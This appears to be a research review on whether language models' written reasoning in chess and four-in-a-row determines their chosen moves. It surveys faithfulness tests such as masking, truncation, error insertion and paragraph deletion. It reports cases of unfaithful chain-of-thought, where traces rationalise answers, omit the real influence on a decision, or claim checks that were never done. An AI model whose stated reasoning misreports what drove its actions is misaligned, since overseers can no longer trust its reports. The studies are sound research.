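| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 82.5 | 66.9 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 81.9 | 65.1 | 86.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 53.5 | 35.6 | 73.6 | 47.1 |

Gemini and Sol gave a line with at least one mistake in more than a third of ordinary positions. Queen's small lead over Gemini in lines that were sound throughout could be due to chance, and it comes entirely from better first moves. When the first move in an ordinary position was sound, the rest of the line was also sound in 71% of cases for Gemini and Sol, and in 69% for Queen. In puzzles the figures were 81% for Gemini, 79% for Sol and 75% for Queen. Leela's network improved the choice of first move much more clearly than the rest of the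 line.

These comparisons would be more reliable if the lines had a fixed length. The prompt left the length up to each model, and a model that writes two plies has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that writes seven.

The results also fit poorly with a constant chance of error per ply. If Sol's puzzle lines averaged four plies and every ply had the first move's success rate of 81.9%, only 45% of the lines would be free of mistakes, but 65.1% were. Later plies may be easier because a puzzle's first move often leads to forced replies. The counting method also raises the figure, because almost no legal reply by the losing side counts as a mistake once a line has reached a clearly won position.

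Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5, because Stockfish's check of the line doesn't cover what the text says about the moves. Sol's prompt included Stockfish's best lines. On the use of chess concepts, Sol's own explanations scored 3.61, Gemini's 3.30, Luna's 2.94 and Queen's 2.76. One of Queen's printed analyses wrongly describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square; Black's knights start on b8 and g8. On the soundness of the variations discussed, Gemini scored 3.55, Queen and Sol both 3.51, and Luna 2.82.

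Such grades are only a rough guide. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier language-model judge on 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. The judge still gave 39.8% of these commentaries at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

All of these tests judged the models' final explanations, not their reasoning traces. The prompt asked Sol, Luna and Gemini for an analysis, a move, a line, some alternatives and an evaluation. These three models may have written many false lines in their hidden traces and corrected them before answering, or they may have reasoned from accurate lines and summarised them badly. Queen has no separate trace. It writes its analysis before naming its move, so errors in its printed lines could have influenced its choice.

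## Whether the chosen move follows from the written reasoning

An error in a written line can spoil the move only if the move depends on that line. Researchers can look for this dependence by checking whether the text and the move agree, or by hiding the moves in the text and asking another model which move the text supports. Both methods examine only finished text, so they can't show that the text influenced the move. To show that, researchers have to change the text and see whether the move changes too. For example, they can swap in a different explanation, cut the reasoning short or plant an error in it.

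Few chess studies run any of these tests. Of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only 5 evaluated whether a stated explanation matched the decision process. Among the 28 groups that involved language models, 4 did so, while 18 checked legality or board tracking. Nobody independently coded the whole set a second time, so a count this small could easily shift by one or two. Even detailed work on explanations often leaves out faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues judge chess explanations by accuracy, substantiation and coherence, but an explanation could do well on all three even if it had nothing to do with how the model picked its move.

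### Agreement between the text and the move

Agreement between the written reasoning and the chosen move is the weakest evidence of faithfulness. A model that works out the move h3 from its lines will write text that agrees with h3, but so will a model that picks h3 at a glance and then justifies it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues use agreement as their standard, calling a trace unfaithful when it is inconsistent with the chosen move.

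Cases where the chosen move disagrees with the written reasoning are more informative than cases where it agrees. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to write chess traces in a fixed format. Each trace gives a likely continuation and a winning chance for every candidate move, then names the best move. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only good final moves, the named move was the candidate with the highest written winning chance in 72% of positions for the Qwen model and 31% for the DeepSeek model.

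The DeepSeek model still found the best move in 54% of positions. So in at least 23% of positions, it chose the best move after a trace whose winning chances didn't match its conclusion. Those winning chances can't have decided the move in the way the trace implies, although other parts of the text might have.

Agreement also means little when a trace covers only one candidate, because that candidate automatically has the highest winning chance. The Qwen model's traces covered an average of 1.65 different candidates, so if every trace included at least one, at least 35% included only one.

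### Recovering the move from the text

In Parfenova's recovery test, a decoder model receives a position and GPT-4.1-mini's explanation with the moves masked, and must name the move GPT-4.1-mini chose. She used 200 Lichess endgame puzzles rated between 500 and 2000, and had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in three styles: briefly, as a calculation, and as a teacher would.

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the chosen move in 38–40% of cases, depending on the style, and the puzzle's correct move in 6–9%. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move in 7–8% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 6–10%.

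The gap between chosen and correct moves is partly due to GPT-4.1-mini's poor play. Its move matched the solution in 7–10% of cases and was legal in only 42–59%, which means many of the explanations supported illegal moves.

The gap between decoders is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations, and it may often pick the same move from the position alone. As a control, Parfenova showed the other two decoders only the board for 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each decoder's first guess was GPT-4.1-mini's move.

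| What the decoder saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

With masked text, both decoders did only slightly better than with the board alone, and the differences could be due to chance. When the moves were visible, the decoders could mostly read the answer directly from the text.

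In many of the misses, the model did not return a usable move. Llama returned one for only 44% of the strictly masked explanations in this experiment and Qwen for 37%, although both had nearly always done so in the run with all 200 puzzles. Among usable answers, strictly masked text raised Llama's success rate from 9% to 17%, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the comparison includes only 76 and 65 answers.

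Explanations in the calculation style averaged 146 words, compared with 44 for the brief ones, yet GPT-4.1-mini recovered the move no more often from the longer text. The masking may be responsible, because a calculation consists largely of moves. The maximal mask removes moves, squares and direct descriptions of moves. It would turn the first invented trace on the example position into something like this:

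> The knight has no defender, so [...] wins it and evens the material. But then Black plays [...]. The king can't go to [...], and my own pawns are on [...], so [...] is forced, and [...] is mate. So [...] loses. The king needs an escape square first, so I play [...].

Six different pawn moves would give the white king an escape square, so a decoder could easily miss h3, even if the model had chosen it based on exactly these lines. The second invented trace ends by taking the knight because it is free, so a decoder would easily recover Rxe5. The trace whose move doesn't follow from its analysis would therefore do better on the recovery test than the one whose move does.

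A lighter mask can instead leave in words that reveal the move. Parfenova checked 60 explanations and found that her strict mask still left words about promotion in 57% of them, and in a pawn ending such a word can be enough to identify the move. The choice of mask can therefore raise or lower the recovery rate, so a low rate is poor evidence that the explanation was unrelated to the move.

### Swapping in an explanation of another position

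To find out whether explanations affect a model's preferences, Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B a position and an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini, followed by a request for the best move. She scored every legal move $m$ by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\text{score}(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(t_i\mid \text{position},\ \text{explanation},\ t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The table shows how often the correct move was among the three with the highest scores, in 50 puzzles.

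| What the scorer saw | Brief | Calculation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 42% | 40% | 36% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 26% | 22% | 30% |

Irrelevant explanations clearly do harm in only two of the three styles. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 4 to 30 points for brief explanations and from 6 to 30 for calculations. The 6-point drop in the teaching style is too small to establish an effect.

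The right explanation, masked or unmasked, did not reliably change how the scorer ranked the correct move. But unmasked text raised the share of puzzles in which the scorer ranked GPT-4.1-mini's move first, from 8–10% with the board alone to 40–60%. The higher figure is probably close to the maximum, since the scorer ranked only legal moves and about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were illegal.

These results show that explanations can influence a model's choice of move, but not that GPT-4.1-mini's explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what led it to its own moves. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations and Qwen2.5-32B read them, so the rankings only show how Qwen responds to another model's explanations.

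Using the same model for both roles wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a model picks h3 in the example position before it writes anything, and then writes that the king needs an escape square. If an experimenter replaces this text with a paragraph about a passed pawn from another game, the model may well choose a different move, because any text in its input can affect its output. In normal play, however, the model would read its own text, which it wrote to support h3 and which would push it towards that move. Its explanations would still be rationalisations, even though irrelevant text can change its move. A test of faithfulness has to change the reason the model gives and leave the rest of its text unchanged.

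It is also uncertain how far these results apply to models like o1. Parfenova mostly studied ordinary models that explained a move in a short paragraph, without the rejected candidates and revised choices found in a long reasoning trace. She did include Qwen3-32B among the models that wrote explanations, but could extract a move from only 6% of its answers.

### Reasoning models on ordinary questions

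Most evidence on whether reasoning models rationalise comes from outside chess. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and the correct answer to the other is no.

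One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and one trace included the correct reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and one of these traces included the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. The order of the names evidently affected the answer, but the traces contained no mention of it.

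The researchers collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they flagged 1.84% without thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small thinking budget.

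Reasoning models may rationalise more often than these low rates suggest. A model that recalls the right answer and then writes a justification for it will answer both versions correctly and pass the test. In chess, a model could likewise recognise a good move immediately and justify it afterwards without contradicting itself. Arcuschin and colleagues describe this kind of consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

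Some flagged pairs may also have innocent explanations. Different wording could lead a model to recall different facts, and its answer could then follow from those facts. But in a typical model, about 18% of the flagged pairs involved a change of argument without any change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. Some questions may also be ambiguous. The researchers put the remaining ambiguity at around 2%, well above the flagging rates for R1 and for Claude with thinking, so ambiguity could account for many of the pairs flagged for those two models.

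Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its rate of unfaithful reasoning. With the smaller budget, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one, it tended to invent reasons for a yes or a no.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unacknowledged leaps in logic in correct solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, had to show that an equation could not hold for any exponent of 2 or more. It tried one set of numbers for exponent 2, then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every other case. In chess, this would be like considering one black reply and then claiming that no reply refutes the move. The reasoning models made such leaps less often than their ordinary counterparts from the same developers.

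Other research suggests that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, but the tests are narrow. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did substantially better than ordinary models, but the experiment used a single benchmark and only one kind of hint, which invited the model to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than the text a model shows its readers. If so, tests of finished chess explanations could understate how faithful the internal traces are.

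Researchers still find unfaithful traces when they don't plant hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many such cases in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Some traces contain no false statements about the reasons for an action but omit so much that a reader couldn't predict the action from them.

The method of reversed questions would be easy to adapt to chess. Flipping the example position and swapping the colours gives `4r1k1/5ppp/8/8/4N3/8/5PPP/3R2K1`, with Black to move. Every move has an exact counterpart, so Rxe4 loses just as Rxe5 did, and h6 replaces h3. Suppose a model nearly always plays h3 as White but nearly always takes the knight as Black, and its traces describe the board correctly in both cases. Something the traces don't mention, such as the colour it is playing, must then be affecting its choice.

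### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut some samples of written reasoning short and inserted errors into others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often reached the correct answer despite such errors. Gao (2023) also found that disrupting the logic often left the conclusion unchanged.

An answer may stay the same after such a change because the question is easy enough to answer without any text, or because the model noticed the error and corrected for it, so an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a sign of rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and reveal little about its inner workings.

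A limited literature search found no study that cuts short a chess trace or inserts an error into one. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from four-in-a-row traces. A chess version could use the example position and an open-weight model that takes the knight when it answers immediately but plays h3 after writing a trace.

A researcher could stop such a trace at successive points and have the model answer immediately, perhaps 50 times at each point. If h3 is already the usual answer after the opening words, the rest of the trace probably served to justify it. If the model keeps taking the knight until the trace reaches the mate and then switches to h3, the line probably caused the switch. The researcher would need to repeat the test with equally long filler in place of the line to rule out an effect of length alone.

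To test the effect of an error, the researcher could change the trace to say that the king can escape to f1 after Rd1+, delete everything that follows and let the model continue. For comparison, another version would contain an equally long false statement with no bearing on the line, for instance that Black's g-pawn is on g6. If $p$ is the share of continuations that end in Rxe5, the effect of the error is

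$$\Delta=p_{\text{relevant error}}-p_{\text{irrelevant error}}$$

If these shares were 40% and 10%, with 50 continuations of each version, $\Delta$ would be 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. That would be good evidence that the move depends on what is written about the king, at least in this position. The researcher would then need to repeat the test in many other positions.

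A $\Delta$ near zero would be harder to interpret, so the researcher would also have to read the continuations. If the model writes that the black rook covers f1 and then chooses h3 again, it is still using the text to choose its move. If it does not dispute that the king can escape, gives no other objection to Rxe5 and still plays h3, something outside the text decided the move.

The experiment would also need errors that make taking the knight look bad. Taking it is the model's default move, so any disruption of the trace might make the model more likely to choose it. If White's h-pawn starts on h3 instead of h2, the king can escape to h2 and the capture is safe. The researcher could then insert the false claim that Rd1+ is mate. If the model declined the knight after this error but still took it after an irrelevant one, the written line would have overridden the default.

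## Whether the deeper moves in the text affect the choice

The closest study of this question, by Chen and colleagues, used four-in-a-row instead of chess to make it less likely that models were playing from memory. They measured how far ahead the models' traces went, tested which parts of the written analysis predicted the move, and then deleted some of the analysis to see whether the move changed.

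### The game and the written trees

Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four pieces in a line, in any direction, wins. Pieces never move, and they don't drop to the bottom of a column as in Connect Four.

The tournament had 27 entries, with a few models entered at two effort levels. Every pair played four times, for a total of 1,404 games. The researchers had complete traces for 14 entries, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models, gpt-oss-120b at medium and high effort, and some ordinary models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These 14 produced 9,696 traces.

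GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. To check these trees, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of these traces and matched it exactly in 75.0%. The typical mismatch was a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the first-ply moves that the person had marked but only 84% of the fourth-ply moves. It added wrong moves about as often as it missed real ones, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

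The models did not look far ahead. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across models, with individual models' averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The 140 traces transcribed by hand contained 800 candidate moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 later moves. The models listed nearly six candidates per turn but wrote a reply to at most 23% of them.

### Breadth and depth

Models with larger trees won more games, including within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote larger trees and won more often than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search improves play, because the same network ran at both settings. But a higher effort setting can change more than the size of the tree, including how carefully the model reads the board. The comparison shows that more reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b, but not that the larger tree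 was the reason.

To separate the effects of breadth and depth, the researchers used both to predict each model's win rate in a regression. Breadth, the number of candidates, had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025). Depth, the length of the longest line, had a coefficient of −0.015 (p = 0.82), indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the stronger models won mainly by considering more candidates. This is plausible because a player in this game who overlooks the one square that blocks an opponent's three loses at once, and a longer list of candidates is more likely to include that square.

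The regression is weaker evidence about depth than the bare result suggests. It compares only 14 entries, and those that listed more candidates also tended to look further ahead, which makes the effects of breadth and depth hard to separate. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.13 for the effect of depth, so depth could have no effect, or one larger than the estimate for breadth.

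### Four rules for predicting the move

Chen and colleagues next asked which rule best predicted a model's move from its written tree. All their rules use the same static evaluation, which counts patterns on the board:

$$h(s)=w_{\text{c}}\big(\phi_{\text{c}}^{\text{self}}-\phi_{\text{c}}^{\text{opp}}\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\big(C_{\text{self}}\,\phi_i^{\text{self}}-C_{\text{opp}}\,\phi_i^{\text{opp}}\big)$$

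The term $\phi_{\text{c}}$ measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre. The other four terms count two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row, in lines the opponent hasn't blocked. The factor $C$ applies to the player about to move, and the other player's factor is 1. The weights $w$ and the factor $C$ are fitted to each model's moves.

A rule gives every candidate position $s_i$ a value $V(s_i)$ and turns the values into probabilities:

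$$P(s_i)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, with static scores of 5 and 4. It mentions no reply to B and one reply to A, after which the position scores 3. The table shows how the rules would treat this tree. At later plies, the full-tree and discounted rules alternate between the two players, as in minimax backup.

| Rule | Value of a candidate position $s_i$ | A | B | Probability of A |
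|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | $\min_{s'}V(s')$ over the written replies, or $h(s_i)$ if there are none | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Myopic | $h(s_i)$ | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| Discounted, with $\gamma=0.5$ | $(1-\gamma)\,h(s_i)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s')$, or $h(s_i)$ if there are no replies | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| No tree | $h(s_i)$, for every legal move | 5 | 4 | below 73% |

A rule predicts well if it gives high probabilities to the moves a model played. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced too few usable trees to include, which left 13 entries. The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 better than the full-tree rule did. In turns where only one of these two rules picked the move the model played, the myopic rule did so 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers fitted $\gamma$ to the data, it was near zero for every model.

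The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the tree, which suggests that the list of candidates matters. But part of this gap comes from which turns the analysis included. It excluded turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree, so the tree-based rules picked from a short list that always contained that move, while the no-tree rule had to pick from every empty square.

To check whether their method could tell the full-tree and myopic rules apart, Chen and colleagues simulated players who followed each rule and fitted both rules to the simulated moves. For 12 of the 13 entries, the method identified the right rule whichever one the players followed. It failed only for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest turns. But the simulated players judged positions with the same formula as the fitted rules. A real model might use its deeper lines but judge the final positions differently,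 and the check doesn't show whether the method would detect that.

The formula may misjudge many of those final positions. Shannon warned against scoring a position in the middle of an exchange, and a written line can likewise stop in the middle of a series of threats. The model may write "and then I win" in its trace, but the tree records only the moves. GPT-5's instructions add another distortion. If a model wrote that the opponent threatened three squares in a row, GPT-5 recorded three alternative replies, although the opponent would need all three squares to carry out the threat.

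The full-tree rule also compares candidates unfairly when only some of them have written replies. In the example above, it lowers A's score for the opponent's reply but scores B as if the opponent had passed. A sensible player would expect a reply to B too. If that reply also lowered B's score by about two points, A would still be the better move, and a player who had used the tree properly would choose it. That choice would then count as evidence for the myopic rule. Since at least 77% of the candidates in the hand-transcribed traces had no written reply, such comparisons must have been common. The factor $C$ can correct for some of this because it weights threats differently depending on whose turn it is.

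To test whether the choice of patterns had favoured the myopic rule, the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general evaluation. It counted each possible mixture of own and opposing pieces across all groups of four squares in a line, and gave each mixture its own weight. The myopic rule still did better than the full-tree rule for every entry on the measure used to fit the rules, and it picked the right move more often for 12 of the 13. The value of $\gamma$ was zero for ten entries, 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

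Chen and colleagues describe these three values as small, but a $\gamma$ of 0.44 gives the written replies nearly half the weight in a candidate's value. The finding that models ignore their deeper moves is therefore less certain for gpt-oss-120b than for most of the others. The general evaluation still only counts pieces in short lines, so it can't detect a win that takes several forced moves. A better test would score the position at the end of each move sequence by its true value, which other researchers have computed for some positions in this game.

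### Deleting parts of the trace

The fitted rules show which parts of a trace predict the move, but not which parts influence it. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its function, the candidate move it belonged to, and the ply of every future move it mentioned. As a check, a person labelled 150 paragraphs. Claude agreed with the person on every paragraph that announced the final decision and found 98% of the moves the person had marked.

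The researchers put each shortened trace back into the model's input, ended the reasoning there and had the model name its move, so it could not write the missing analysis again. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models.

| What the researchers deleted | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
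| The decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with first-ply paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with second-ply paragraphs also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the decision changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns, so the models weren't just copying their stated decision. Deleting the chosen move's branch had a much larger effect than deleting another large branch. This is strong evidence against the computation account, under which it shouldn't matter which branch is deleted. It also shows that the text was more than a justification in the turns where the move changed.

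The models played the same move in 40% to 68% of turns even after the researchers removed the branch analysing that move. They may have settled on it before they analysed it. But the researchers kept the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its threats. If those paragraphs mention that the opponent has three in a row with one end open, a model can find the blocking move without further analysis. Researchers could check how many of these moves needed written reasoning by having the models play the same positions without it.

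Restoring the first-ply paragraphs brought back nearly all the original moves. According to the method description, these paragraphs mention first-ply moves and no later ones. The last step then restored paragraphs that mention only second-ply moves. A paragraph like "if I play here, they block there, and then I win" mixes plies, so it stayed deleted in both steps. The models could therefore reach the same decision more than 95% of the time without most of their complete lines. The experiment did not measure the effect of restoring complete lines.

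The restored paragraphs may contain conclusions that the model reached by looking further ahead. In the chess example, the sentence "So Rxe5 loses" names only a first-ply move, but the model may have written it because it had found the mate at the fourth ply. The labels include a category for verdicts that close a branch. Once such a verdict is back in the text, the model can reject the capture without the line that refutes it. Stockfish would look just as myopic in a test like this, because deleting a line no longer affects its choice after it has carried the line's score back to the candidate move.

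The deeper lines about a chosen move will usually support it, because a model that found a refutation would probably choose another move. Deleting these supporting lines should then leave the move unchanged, even if the model would have chosen differently had they refuted it.

A line that refutes a tempting move is therefore a better test. The control condition may include some such lines, because the researchers also removed the deeper paragraphs from the largest branch that the model had rejected. The chosen move changed in at most 2.1% of turns. This result counts against the search account, but the restored paragraphs could again include verdicts like "So Rxe5 loses", and the largest rejected branch may not be about a move that looked good at first.

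Researchers could settle much of this by restoring only the first-ply paragraphs that come before the deeper analysis. In the chess example, the text would include the claim that Rxe5 wins a knight, but not the mate or the verdict. The model should now often take the knight if it had used the line to reject the capture, but should still play h3 if it had compared the candidate moves without using the deeper analysis.

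The published rates are also averages over all the turns tested. Many traces contained no deep lines, so restoring deeper paragraphs couldn't affect those turns. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for turns in which a deep line contradicted the first impression of a move. The 512 turns in which only the full-tree rule predicted the move would be a good place to look for such cases.

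### Why models might ignore their own lines

The explanations that Chen and colleagues offer (scattered information, a habit of reacting to threats, and distrust of unreliable lines) can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If scattered information is the problem, a refutation just before the answer should have more influence than the same refutation several thousand words earlier. If models discount lines because the lines are unreliable, models that write more accurate lines should have a higher $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues didn't test either prediction.

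Some of the results fit the second explanation, a reaction to threats. The factor $C$ was the only fitted parameter that predicted win rate, and models with a higher $C$ won more games. Because it is the opponent's turn right after a candidate move, a higher $C$ in the myopic rule gives the opponent's threats more weight. A player that weights these threats heavily can avoid losing to the opponent's next move without considering each reply, because an unblocked three is already visible on the board.

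### Human players

Chen and colleagues contrast the models with human players, for whom earlier research on the same game found a planning depth of 4 to 6 plies. That figure comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They built a simulated player that scores positions by their patterns, searches the most promising lines further and sometimes overlooks a pattern, then fitted it to each person's moves. In games between 40 people, it predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it. It also predicted how long people took to move, and the squares it searched were related to where people looked.

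The two depth figures measure different things. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the human figure from people's moves, while the language models' figure of 1.78 plies comes from their text. Chen and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. The human figure is also the length of the simulated player's principal variation, whereas the models' figure is that of the longest line of any kind. Using the longest line for people too could only widen the gap.

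Van Opheusden and colleagues are cautious about their estimate of human search depth, which is higher than their participants' informal reports and the estimates in earlier studies. They explain that the simulated player plans only the first few moves concretely, because its errors add up along a line of moves, and that it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When they made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, but depth still rose with experience across a range of stopping rules. Fitting the same simulated player to language models' moves would give a fairer comparison with humans.

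The evidence that depth matters to human skill is also more mixed than the contrast implies. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions and estimated that their ratings rose by 90 Elo points. They attribute about 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. In another experiment, people planned further ahead when they had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but didn't play measurably better. For people as well as models, noticing what is on the board seems to matter at least as much as looking far ahead.

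People who have just learned a game may plan more like the language models do. According to Chen and colleagues, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners imagine play quickly and without much depth. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is efficient because it gives beginners fairly good moves for little effort. On this account, the language models choose moves as a beginner does, even though the lines they write look like an expert's.

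Studies of chess players thinking aloud are closer in method to the study of traces. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) analysed what players said they were thinking while choosing a move. He found that masters and weaker players did not differ greatly in how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched. Even grandmasters rarely mentioned more than a hundred continuations. Spoken depth was therefore a poor guide to his players' skill, much as written depth was in the language models. Later chess research has attributed experts' strength to better pattern recognition, deeper search or both.

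Spoken analysis isn't a perfect record of thought either. According to *How to think in chess?*, an online article, de Groot knew that it was difficult to think and talk at once, although his players generally said they had chosen their moves much as they would in a tournament. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a pattern in which players narrow the choice to two candidates, analyse those in detail and try to confirm the one they prefer. If models have learned to write this way from human analysis, many of their deepest lines will only confirm a move they already prefer, and an experimenter can delete those lines without changing the move. The same experiment can't be run on human players, because their thoughts can't be edited.

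### Whether the result carries over to chess

Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusions hold beyond a single game. To play well in chess while choosing myopically, a model would have to detect most of what matters in the position right after a candidate move. This is easier in four-in-a-row, where an immediate threat is always a line of pieces with an empty square. Four-in-a-row also has forced sequences, because a player has to block every new three. But in chess they are common, and they often end in something that is hard to foresee from the first position. After Rxe5 in the example position, a material count shows nothing wrong until the fourth ply.

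Good results in tactical chess puzzles wouldn't prove that a model had used its written lines, because the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues solved nearly all of its puzzles by static evaluation alone. A language model with a much weaker evaluation would gain more from its lines. Deeper plies are therefore most likely to decide the move in models that recognise fewer patterns, or in positions that contain unfamiliar ones.

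Other features of chess could make models rely on their lines less. Errors accumulate more easily along a chess line because pieces move and are captured, whereas following a line in four-in-a-row only requires adding one piece at a time. A model that had learned how unreliable its chess lines were could reasonably give them little weight. A model might also play a move from memory, in which case neither its shallow nor its deep analysis would matter much.

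No published study appears to have repeated the tree-fitting or the removal experiment in chess. Such a study would have to cover both the exploration of concrete continuations and the faithfulness of the stated reasoning, which Ciancarini and Pareschi classify separately in their review of chess research. The nearest evidence comes from *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, which tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in atomic chess, a variant where every capture also destroys the pieces around it. The models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under these rules as under normal rules in the same positions. More reasoning reduced the losses under atomic rules, but a gap remained.

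In the traces, the researchers found what they call "unpropagated" refutations. The term seems to mean that a model discovered why a move fails but didn't use that result in its decision, as in the second invented trace on the example position. A myopic chooser would do the same when a deep line contradicts its first impression. They identified the pattern by reading traces, so it doesn't show how often deeper moves go unused. If they had only summaries of the reasoning, a summary could also have left out the model's reason for dismissing the refutation.

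In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models that would suit a chess version of the removal experiment. The models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and their traces consist entirely of chess moves. Each trace lists several possible continuations before the model commits to a move. The researchers did not test whether deleting the later moves changed the choice.

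These traces contain no prose, so an experimenter could delete everything after the first ply without leaving behind a written verdict such as "So Rxe5 loses". If the model then took the knight in positions like the example, its choice would have depended on the deeper moves. Shen and colleagues have released their models and code, so other researchers could run this test.

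## How training affects whether the written lines carry the choice

The models that Chen and colleagues tested in four-in-a-row made little use of their deeper lines. Transformers may be unable to gather scores from a long passage of text and compare them, or training may not have taught these models to base a move on what they had written. Researchers can investigate this by training models on different kinds of chess text and comparing how they choose moves.

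### Search by a program and search in text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text from chess and three other board games, but no ordinary prose. The model reads a position and writes the legal moves, with an estimate of the chance of winning after each one. It learned its chess estimates from Stockfish. It can also write the position that follows a move, and was correct for 99.6% of randomly generated positions, so it can keep track of the board.

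In external search, an ordinary program manages the search tree. It follows a promising path to a position it has not yet examined, has the network write out that position and evaluate its moves, and updates its estimates for the moves along the path. Each round is called a simulation. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per move |
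|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The ratings are tied to a list for blitz games, in which the searching versions would have run out of time. Schultz and colleagues warn that this makes the estimates for those versions inaccurate, but more search clearly made the system stronger. Like Stockfish, the system is designed so that its move depends on the search tree.

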